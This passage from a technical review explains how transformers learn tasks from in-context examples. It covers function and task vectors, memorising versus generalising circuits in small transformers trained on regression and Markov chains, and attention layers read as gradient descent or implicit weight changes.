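| Lowercase to uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
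| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |

On the letter task, the vector produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. It did much better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which Dong and colleagues match to the two exceptions in their proof. The letter task is the strongest evidence for the limit because the model solved it perfectly from examples, whereas several of the other mixed tasks were hard even with examples in the prompt.

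The derivation cannot fully describe real models. Taken literally, it predicts that a task vector will fail at plain uppercasing too, because a rank-one matrix gives every letter the same output, differing only in scale. Llama-7B presumably takes the letter from the query and only the change of case from the vector. If so, the limit applies to what one vector can convey, not to what the later layers can compute.

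Using more than one vector improves accuracy slightly. In four-example prompts on Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues inserted a different vector at every arrow, which raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) likewise find in *One Task Vector is not Enough* that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

### The same task in another format

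If a function vector were simply the name of a program, it would stay the same however the prompt presents the task. Function vectors do still work fairly well after small changes to the prompt. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's vectors in 20 other templates, with different prefixes and separators, and accuracy without examples averaged 40.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original template.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger changes, presenting seven relations, such as antonym and cause-effect, as open-ended examples in English, as open-ended examples in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the function vectors for a relation from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine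 similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

An antonym vector's effect depends on the language and format of the examples it came from. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation. An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples made the model favour the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

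Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. In every model, the top five such heads did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads. Their summed outputs, which the researchers call concept vectors, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but could not start one, so the model's most abstract representation of a task is not the one that starts it.

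A signal that controls the next token should depend somewhat on format, because producing the letter that answers a multiple-choice question requires a different signal from producing a word. Nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a task component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a task part that are orthogonal, and the format part accounts for 90% of the vector's squared length. If the parts for different formats and different tasks are also orthogonal, two tasks in the same format have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the same task in two formats has a similarity of 0.1. This would fit both the observed similarities and the French antonyms, but Opiełka and colleagues did not test this decomposition.

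Instructions are another way to present a task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and compared them with vectors from examples on 50 tasks. In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor examples. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had seven in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. These overlaps are small, but two random sets of 20 from the 8B models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

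Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also found that instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models could steer base models, which lack that tuning. The base models could respond to a signal that they were much worse at producing themselves, which is further evidence that the later computation doesn't depend on how the signal arises.

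### Scaling as well as adding

The function vectors above are added to the residual stream. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that examples also do something else at every attention head. A head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to, so it can be split exactly into two parts:

*u* = *w* · *u*′ + *b*.

Here *u*′ is what the head would output if it gave the examples no attention, *w* is the share of attention that remains on the other tokens, and *b* is what the examples add to the output. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, *w* is 0.3, so the examples add *b* and shrink *u*′ to 30% of its size. The effect of this scaling depends on the query, because *u*′ does. The scaling is equivalent to temporarily rescaling the weights that process the head's output.

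A task operator records *w* and *b* at every head, layer and position type, averages them over prompts, and replays them on a query without examples. The equation is exact for a single prompt, but the averages are approximate. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
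| Reversing a sequence | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Maths problems (MATH500) | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |

The operator seems to reproduce the effect of the examples rather than improve answers in general. Examples barely helped Llama 3.1 8B on the same maths problems, and the operator didn't help it either.

Much of the improvement on sequence tasks comes from applying an operator at more positions. On Qwen3-4B, an operator applied only to the fixed words of the template scored 67.2% on translation but 7.8% on reversing a sequence. Applying it to the query's content and the generated answer as well raised the reversal score to 39.1%.

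Xiong, Sinha and colleagues also tested the two components, scaling and addition, separately at the template words. With either alone, accuracy fell to zero on translation and all the other word and sequence tasks, and they conclude that neither is enough by itself. But an ordinary task vector, with no scaling, scored 43.8% on translation in the same model. Addition may therefore have scored zero because of this particular intervention, which adds a vector at every layer without reducing the rest of each head's output.

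### A selector that depends on format and query

The signal that starts an antonym task changes with the format, which a fixed address for the task would not do. Opiełka and colleagues therefore propose writing the signal as *a*(*f*, *φ*), where *f* is the task and *φ* the format. Patching activations from one format into another still identified the same function-vector heads. This makes a common mechanism with several settings more plausible than a library with a separate program for every combination of task and format.

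The query must also help determine the computation. In the case-switching task, the examples establish that the case should change, but only the query determines the direction. A selector that chose "uppercase" or "lowercase" before the model read the query would be wrong half the time.

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, describe a selector that the network builds in stages. In their theory, which they tested on small transformers trained for regression, the function vector formed so far determines what the next layer collects from the examples. The final feed-forward block then combines the finished vector with the query. Working in stages helps when the possible tasks form a tree, because a rough estimate of the task narrows what the next layer needs to collect. When the tasks follow a Gaussian distribution, a single layer with the same total capacity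 does as well.

A correct task signal is not enough if later layers cannot use it. Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning the Right Latent Variables Necessarily Improve In-Context Learning?*, gave transformers a bottleneck that inferred task information had to pass through. The bottleneck learned to extract the right variables, but the later layers were poor at turning them into robust predictions.

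The selector in these experiments is more like a set of arguments passed to a routine than a key that selects one program. If so, the selection account needs stored routines that accept a task, a format and a query. The selection and composition accounts would then differ only on whether a model can use combinations of settings that never occurred together in training.

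## Small transformers whose stored tasks are known

Nobody has a full list of a large language model's training tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a combination of settings is new to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on a fixed set of *K* artificial tasks. They then compare its predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The ideal selector is given the *K* tasks and infers which of them the prompt probably comes from. The ideal learner is given only the distribution from which the experimenter drew the tasks. The two predictors give different answers on a task outside the training set, so the transformer's answers on such a task show which one it resembles.

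### Regression on a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, applied this method to linear regression. Each task is a vector *w* of eight numbers. Each example pairs an input *x*, also eight numbers, with the output *y* = *w* · *x* plus noise of variance *σ*² = 0.25, and a prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task. The ideal selector estimates *w* as a weighted average of the training tasks,

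*ŵ* = Σ_k *p*_k *w*_k, where *p*_k ∝ exp(−Σ_j (*y*_j − *w*_k · *x*_j)² / 2*σ*²),

so a training task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. The ideal learner uses ridge regression, which fits *w* to the examples while pulling it slightly towards zero:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*.

Here the rows of *X* are the inputs and *y* lists the outputs. The training tasks do not appear in this formula at all.

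The selector and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even in one dimension. Suppose the only training tasks were the slopes 1 and 3, the prompt uses a slope of 1.5, and every example has input 1 and output 1.5. Each example is about 55 times as likely under slope 1 as under slope 3. The selector's estimate is therefore 1.04 after one example and 1.00 after two, and further examples move it even closer to 1, which is the wrong slope. Ridge regression gives 1.5*n*/(*n* + 0.25) after *n* examples, which is 1.2 after one and 1.48 after 16.

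With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the selector, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, even though the selector would have had a lower loss on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues then gave the network two and four times as much data on the same tasks, which would be expected to encourage memorising. The extra data made the network less like ridge regression below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but more like it above that threshold. With 2¹⁵ training tasks, the network matched ridge regression on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the selector did poorly.

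Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network was still selecting among stored tasks, but had stored them imprecisely because there were so many. They replaced each stored task in the ideal selector with a range of similar tasks, and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed selector, so in this setting training on a finite list of tasks can produce a general learning procedure. The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to the network's departure from the best predictor for its training tasks, but ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer for someone who expects any task from the general distribution.

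The threshold varies with the setup. It fell when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a smaller network it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and it rose when they made that network wider or deeper. For tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions it was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities, which is exponential in the dimension.

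The number of training tasks can also be a misleading measure of their diversity. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, instead looks at the directions in which the tasks vary. In a simplified model with linear attention, the network generalises to any task within the space that the training tasks span, including parts of it that contained no training tasks, but not to tasks outside that space. For example, if no training task used the eighth input number, the network would not generalise to a task that does, even after training on a million tasks.

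### Choosing between families of functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a mixture of two families of functions. In one mixture, half the prompts used linear functions of 20 inputs, and the other half used linear functions in which only two of the 20 inputs mattered. Every prompt had a newly drawn function, so the network had to identify the family and then fit a function within it, rather than memorise a list of functions.

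The network did about as well on each family as networks trained on that family alone, so it needed almost no extra examples to choose between the families. However, it selected a way of learning from examples rather than a fixed input-output program. When about four of the 20 inputs mattered, it did not clearly select one way of learning, and its predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks.

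A second mixture consisted of straight lines and sinusoids. The network fitted either kind well, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of the two in which both parts were large. It also failed on sinusoids with very low or very high frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training functions had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that the ability to learn in context may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to extrapolate.

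The sums test composition directly, and the network failed on them despite having mastered both parts. But nothing in its training suggested that functions could be added. The training data also contained no noise, so Bayes' rule gives no answer for such a sum, as with the small GPT-2's mixed prompts. Text often combines one operation with another, so training a language model on it encourages composition more than this network's training did.

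### Four strategies for a Markov chain

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task that resembles predicting words more than regression does, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits that solve it. The task uses Markov chains, which move between states at random, with the probability of the next state depending only on the current one. With ten states, a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities describes the whole chain. The experimenter draws *K* such tables at random and keeps them fixed. Each training sequence comes from one of these chains, and a two-layer transformer has to predict every next state.

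There are four natural strategies, because the network can either memorise or generalise, and can use either the frequencies of single states or those of transitions. Suppose it has read 100 states and is now at A. State B accounts for 15 of the 100. A has come up 20 times before, and B came next on 9 of these occasions. One stored chain fits the sequence far better than any other, and its probability of moving from A to B is 0.40. The strategies then give B these probabilities:

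| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | (15 + 1)/(100 + 10) = 0.15 |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows A | (9 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.33 |
| 1-Mem | Which stored chain fits the state frequencies | 0.40 |
| 2-Mem | Which stored chain fits the transitions | 0.40 |

If several stored chains are still plausible, the memorising strategies average their predictions, weighting each chain by its probability given the sequence. They differ only in how they calculate that probability. 1-Mem multiplies the chain's overall probabilities for the states in the sequence. 2-Mem multiplies its probabilities for the transitions between those states, which distinguish better between similar chains.

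2-Mem is the best strategy for the training chains, and 2-Gen is the best for new ones. With 128 stored chains, 2-Mem only has to identify the right one, which takes seven bits of information, while 2-Gen has to estimate 90 independent probabilities. 2-Mem therefore comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, and 2-Gen needs around 10,000 to match it.

Park and colleagues found all four strategies in trained networks. They tested whether a network used transitions by shuffling the sequence, which preserves the state frequencies but destroys the order. To test for memorisation, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to a fresh set of random tables. A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. They could also reconstruct training tables from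 the neurons of the feed-forward blocks when the network was memorising, but not when it was using 2-Gen. This reconstruction is unusually direct evidence of storage, though they describe it as preliminary.

The strategy depends on the number of chains and the length of training. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, every network began with 1-Gen. Networks trained on few chains moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Networks trained on many chains switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Networks trained on an intermediate number first switched to 2-Gen and later drifted into 2-Mem, losing their ability to handle new chains.

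### A circuit that estimates and a circuit that recognises

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with the largest effects formed a different circuit for each strategy.

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head. In the first layer, attention copies each state's predecessor into its position. In the second, the current state, say A, attends to every position whose predecessor was A. Averaging the states at those positions gives how often each state has followed A. All the information about the chain comes from the sequence, so the circuit works equally well on a chain that was not in its training data.

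The 2-Mem circuit also begins by copying each state's predecessor, but then it does something different. The first feed-forward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code *λ*. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the codes, and the second feed-forward block, written *ψ*, combines this average with the current state to predict the next one:

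*φ*_n = (1/*n*) Σ_i *λ*(*s*_{i−1}, *s*_i), *p̂*_n = *ψ*(*s*_n, *φ*_n).

The average *φ*_n is a task vector. Gibson and colleagues call the whole circuit a task recognition head and describe it as an encoder, a pool and a decoder.

The encoding needs the feed-forward block to preserve information about transitions. A sequence that alternates between A and B and one that has long runs of each can both be half A and half B. If the code for a pair were just a code for its first state plus a code for its second, the two sequences would have the same average code. Because the feed-forward block is nonlinear, it can give each pair its own code, so that the averages differ.

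Three tests support this interpretation. In one, Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 128 chains, saved the task vectors from sequences of one chain, and inserted them while the network read sequences of another. The network then predicted the next state by applying the first chain's transition table to the current state of the sequence it was reading. The task vector therefore determines which transition table the network uses, while the current state reaches the decoder by another route.

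The second test measures how much information the vector carries about which chain produced the sequence. The maximum is log₂*K* bits for *K* equally likely chains, or 7 bits for 128 chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated the information from the codes for pairs, assuming that the vector varies between sequences in a roughly Gaussian way. The estimate rose towards the maximum during training.

These two results would also be possible if the vector were a compressed record of the transitions in the sequence. To compare the two possibilities, the researchers trained linear decoders in the third test to read either the chain's identity or its transition frequencies from the vector. They used vectors optimised for either identity or transition frequencies as benchmarks. When *K* was not too large for the network's width, the transformer's vectors revealed more about the chain's identity than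 vectors optimised for transition frequencies did. The transformer's vectors never revealed more about transition frequencies than vectors optimised for identity did. The memorising network seems to represent how probable each stored chain is, as the selection account would predict.

### A training race and a limit on memory

The first threshold, at about 94 chains, separates networks that memorise straight away from those that form an induction head. The change is sharp. In 64 training runs with exactly 94 chains and different random starts, some networks formed the head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

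Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture,

*p̂* = *ϑp̂*_a + (1 − *ϑ*)*p̂*_b,

where *a* and *b* are two circuits. Training increases *ϑ* if circuit *a* gives the correct state a higher probability than *b* does. The training signal that reaches circuit *a* is itself proportional to *ϑ*, so a circuit that falls behind also learns more slowly. An early lead can then decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but above the threshold the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. With enough chains, the induction head wins.

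They also worked out why the induction head forms so suddenly, using a simplified transformer with eight main parameters and a set of learned biases towards particular positions. Two numbers do most of the work: *δ*, one of the position biases, controls attention to the previous state, and *β*, one of the eight parameters, controls the matching of states. Early in training they grow at roughly constant rates,

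d*β*/d*t* ≈ *I* · *H*_N/(3*N*), d*δ*/d*t* ≈ *F*/(3*N*),

where *N* is the length of the sequence, *H*_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, and *I* and *F* are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains. *F*, which is about 0.08 here, reflects a slight tendency of random chains to return to a state two steps after leaving it. This quirk has little to do with the final algorithm, but it pushes *δ* in the right direction. For a long time the loss hardly changes. Once both numbers are large enough, attention becomes selective and the loss drops steeply. When the researchers altered the sequences to remove the quirk, *δ* grew with the square of time instead of linearly, as the theory predicted.

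Gibson and colleagues tested the idea of a race with two interventions. In the first, they slowed the growth of previous-state attention by reducing its gradient to a tenth, without changing what the network computes from its current weights. The threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they made memorising faster by giving the second feed-forward block the identity of the chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first result is cleaner because the network's capacity was unchanged, so only the course of training can explain the shift.

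The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, marks the point beyond which the network should never switch from generalising to memorising. Nobody has observed this directly, because a network that has not yet memorised its chains might still do so with more training. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept generalising before their training loss fell below that of 2-Gen, which requires some memorising. The time grew roughly as

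1/(7,000 − *K*)².

If this held exactly, the switch would take four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. A second estimate used the share of chains that a network memorises. Above about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them, and extending the downward trend suggests it would memorise none beyond about 5,000.

The decoder seems to be the main limit. In a stripped-down version of the recognition circuit, adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the threshold, while removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it about tenfold. The size of the task vector also mattered. The network can recognise more chains than it can store the right probabilities for, which is unsurprising given its size. The full transformer has roughly 91,000 weights, while 7,000 chains contain 630,000 independent probabilities, so it could store that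 many only very approximately, if at all.

### The same circuit can learn

The stripped-down network, which has no induction head, fails on new chains when *K* is small. But when Gibson and colleagues trained it on a very large number of chains and gave the task vector about 100 dimensions or more, its loss approached that of 2-Gen on training chains and new chains alike. A vector of that size can hold the frequencies of all 100 possible transitions, so the decoder can read the probabilities from it instead of retrieving them from its weights. Similarly, when the researchers prevented an induction head in the full transformer by forcing the second layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence, all four strategies appeared once the network was wide enough.

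A task vector can therefore be part of either mechanism. With few chains, the network uses the vector to identify which stored chain applies, even when the vector has enough dimensions to describe the chain fully. With many chains and enough dimensions, the same encoder, pool and decoder carry out a general learning procedure. Patching would succeed in both cases because the vector supplies the transition probabilities.

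This weakens the evidence for selection from task vectors and function vectors in language models, because a vector that transfers successfully could either identify a stored program or describe a rule. A description is implausible for antonyms, since a short vector can hardly contain the opposites of thousands of words. But it could contain all of a small rule, such as a new way to sort items into two groups.

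### Why training favours one strategy

A network that memorises its training tasks gets a lower training loss, so it is puzzling that training ever produces one that generalises. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the data better, but it has to store every task, while the generalising one needs only a short formula. They treat training as if it weighed the evidence for the two, with log odds in favour of memorising of

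*η* = *γt*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*C*.

Here *t* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and Δ*C* is its extra complexity. They estimate complexity from the compressed size of the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler predictor wins. Later the evidence builds up and memorising takes over, at the point where *η* is zero:

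*t*\* = (Δ*C* / *γ*Δ*L*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

More tasks increase the extra complexity, Δ*C*, and usually reduce the advantage in loss, Δ*L*. If *α* were 0.5, doubling Δ*C* and halving Δ*L* would delay memorising by a factor of 16.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, a classification task and a simple version of the Markov task in which the network only estimates how often each state occurs. They fitted three numbers to the outputs of trained transformers: *γ*, *α* and an exponent *β* that adjusts the complexity penalty. The formula predicted the networks' behaviour closely, including in conditions left out of the fit. For regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. However, they mostly tested sequences from the training tasks, and a good match to a network's outputs does not show that training involves such weighing. The race in Gibson and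 colleagues' networks is a more concrete mechanism that could produce similar behaviour.

The formula also leads to a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues about training on many tasks. They found that, above their threshold, further training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity in their version of the Markov task, which suggests that some apparent thresholds would disappear with longer training. Their formula allows generalising to last indefinitely if the two predictors become so similar that Δ*L* is close to zero. Gibson and colleagues' second threshold suggests another possible reason for generalising to last, since a network cannot switch to memorising if it lacks the capacity to do so.

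Larger networks don't necessarily generalise sooner. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feed-forward blocks memorised more. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before 2-Gen appeared. They suggest that the wider network memorises sooner, which makes the induction head less likely to prevail.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether memorising and generalising are separate strategies. They studied the regression task with kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts and cannot form circuits. Given increasing amounts of data from only 16 training tasks, it first learned the average task, then came close to ridge regression, and finally, according to their theory, memorised the tasks. They show that the generalising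 solution is approximately the memorising one without its more complicated terms, so on this view a network generalises because it has not finished learning to memorise.

Turnbull and Simon also delayed memorising in transformers by making the set of tasks more like a Gaussian distribution while keeping the number of tasks the same. They conclude that generalisation depends on this resemblance, not on the number of tasks. Their results show that the transition does not require separate circuits, but transformers may still have them. Gibson and colleagues traced different circuits directly in the Markov task. The stripped-down recognition circuit, which can do both jobs, is closer to Turnbull and Simon's account.

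Even when a network has separate strategies, one may help another form as well as compete with it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network could solve either from its weights or from its context. The network settled on a hybrid of the two. Before that, in-context learning appeared for a while, possibly because the hybrid strategy had helped it form.

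### From artificial tasks to language

The numerical thresholds do not carry over to language models. They change with the width of the network, the dimension of the tasks and the training method, and they apply only if the tasks can be counted. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but could not train the network successfully.

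The artificial tasks also make a clean division between selection and learning more likely. All the regression tasks share one form, and so do all the Markov chains, so one short formula for each family can handle every new case. No comparable formula covers translation, arithmetic and film reviews. A language model could have a general procedure for one kind of task, such as matching labels to classes, and depend on stored knowledge for another, such as naming capitals. The networks that drift from 2-Gen to 2-Mem suggest that both can exist in one set of weights.

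In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied this coexistence in small transformers trained on sequences from biased dice, regression tasks and Markov chains. On training tasks, the internal state was close to a weighted average of the separate tasks' vectors, with weights that matched each task's Bayesian probability. On new tasks, the network used directions nearly at right angles to all of these vectors, if training had been diverse enough. It needs these extra directions because the vectors for three training dice, for example, span only a plane, which cannot faithfully represent the five independent probabilities of an unfamiliar six-sided die.

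Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models and found that information about the task was concentrated in a band of middle layers. In one instruction-tuned model, the weighting of different behaviours shifted as the prompt supplied more evidence, much as Bayesian probabilities would. These results resemble the retrieval of stored tasks in small transformers, but give less support to the idea that language models have a separate set of directions for new tasks.

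Their analysis works only when a compact summary of the context is enough to predict what comes next, as with dice and Markov chains. This limit may matter for language. In another experiment, they hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, so that the next bracket depended on the whole history of earlier ones. The internal states no longer settled into a stable vector for each task, and methods for finding task vectors failed.

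## Whether examples can teach a task that is not stored

The clearest support for the learning account again comes from small transformers trained on regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions *y* = *w* · *x*, where *w* and *x* are each lists of 20 random numbers. Every training prompt used a new *w*.

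On functions it had not seen, the network did about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. With 20 examples, which are enough to determine *w* exactly, the network's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives about 1. With 40 examples, it was 0.0006.

Looking up a stored function cannot explain this. The network saw 32 million values of *w* in training, and even the best of them would give an average error of about 0.2 on a new function. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 values. The best of those would give an error of about 0.5, yet this network did about as well as the first. The weights hold a procedure for fitting linear functions, and the prompt supplies the function to fit.

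Transformers trained in the same way on small decision trees learned new trees from 100 examples and did better than standard tree-fitting algorithms. But these networks trained only on prompts made of such examples, so the results show what a transformer can do, but not whether training on text produces the same ability.

### One layer as one step of gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed how a fixed attention layer can do part of this work. Gradient descent fits a function by starting with a guess and repeatedly changing it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear function with weights *W*, *N* examples and a step size *η*, one step changes the weights by

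Δ*W* = −(*η*/*N*) Σ_i (*Wx*_i − *y*_i) *x*_iᵀ.

Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, so the right slope is 2. With *η* = 0.2, one step from a slope of 0 gives a slope of 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1. The prediction for the query 3 is then 3, halfway to the right answer of 6.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without working out the slope first. The construction leaves out softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1. Each example's token holds both its input and its output, and the query's token holds 3 and a blank output of 0. An example's score is its input times the query, which gives 3 and 6. The layer multiplies these scores by the outputs with their signs reversed, adds the results and scales the sum by *η*/*N*:

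0.1 · (3 · (−2) + 6 · (−4)) = −3.

A final change of sign gives 3.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting what the new slope predicts from each output, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer does the same with the remainders and raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. All the layers have the same weights, so the learning takes place entirely in the activations.

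Training can find weights that perform gradient descent on the in-context examples. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer without softmax on regression tasks with ten inputs, its weights matched a set constructed by hand to do this, apart from a scaling factor. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the error unchanged, and both sets failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. A single softmax layer with one head could not match gradient descent, although in theory two heads can roughly match it.

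Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tested standard transformers, with softmax and feed-forward blocks. On noise-free data with eight inputs, a 16-layer network's predictions were much closer to least squares than to one step of gradient descent. The best-matching algorithm changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. They could also decode *w* from the later layers, though they call this evidence preliminary. Larger networks may therefore not be using gradient descent, but the learning account doesn't depend on which algorithm they use.

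Such a procedure can also work on features computed from the raw inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can fit a linear rule to features computed by a preceding feed-forward block, and they used this arrangement to fit sine waves. A similar arrangement in a language model could explain why Li and colleagues' LLaMA2 handled arbitrary labels but not nonsense reviews.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

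A prompt leaves the weights alone, but it can have the same effect on the output as a change to them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what that change would be. Let *a* be an attention layer's output at the query when the prompt has no examples, and *a*_C its output when the examples are there. The feed-forward block multiplies this output by its first weight matrix, *W*. The smallest change to *W* that makes up for removing the examples is

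Δ*W* = *W*(*a*_C − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Multiplying *W* + Δ*W* by *a* gives *Wa*_C, which is what the block would have computed with the full prompt. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the sequence, to later blocks and to networks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers use.

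For example, suppose *W* leaves its input unchanged and the examples change the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Then Δ*W* adds twice the first coordinate to the second. If a different query gives *a* = (0, 1), this Δ*W* has no effect, even if the examples would change the attention output for that query too, so each query generally needs its own Δ*W*.

The equivalence blurs the line between selecting and learning, because people usually think of learning as a change to the weights. It cannot show that a model has learned anything, however, because it holds for any prompt, even one without a task, and for a network with random weights. It also holds for Gibson and colleagues' memorising networks, which only recognise stored chains. Nor does the model ever compute Δ*W*. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive changes as a form of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any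 series of additive changes can be written that way.

Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. They also fitted a single fixed Δ*W* to the effects of one prompt on up to 100 queries. In a one-layer network, this change approximated the prompt's effect on new queries, and the approximation improved when they fitted it to more queries. A single change that works for every input is much closer to a learned rule than a separate change for each input. Skianis and Likas's agents did something similar when they wrote a task vector into a model's weights, although some of those edits only switched on an ability the model already had.

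### Familiar words on an invented map

Regression networks are trained on the same kind of prompt they are later tested on. By contrast, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary language models on a structure invented for the experiment, in *ICLR* (here short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, and Llama-3.1-8B had to continue with a neighbour of the last word.

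As the walk got longer, the model's internal states for the words came to resemble the grid. After about 1,400 words, plotting the average state for each word along the two directions of greatest variation gave a slightly distorted map. On a ring of ten words, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a late one, as they were on the invented ring. Park and colleagues measured the fit by

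Σ_{i,j} *A*_ij ‖*h*_i − *h*_j‖²,

where *h*_i is the average state for word *i*, and *A*_ij is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum is small when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose steeply.

The new structure can coexist with the old one. When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual order still appeared in the two main directions, and the scrambled order in the next two. Even so, with enough context, the model followed the scrambled order.

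A model could also do well by copying a word that it had seen next to the current one. With *n* words, the chance that a given word has already appeared after *l* random draws is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*l*,

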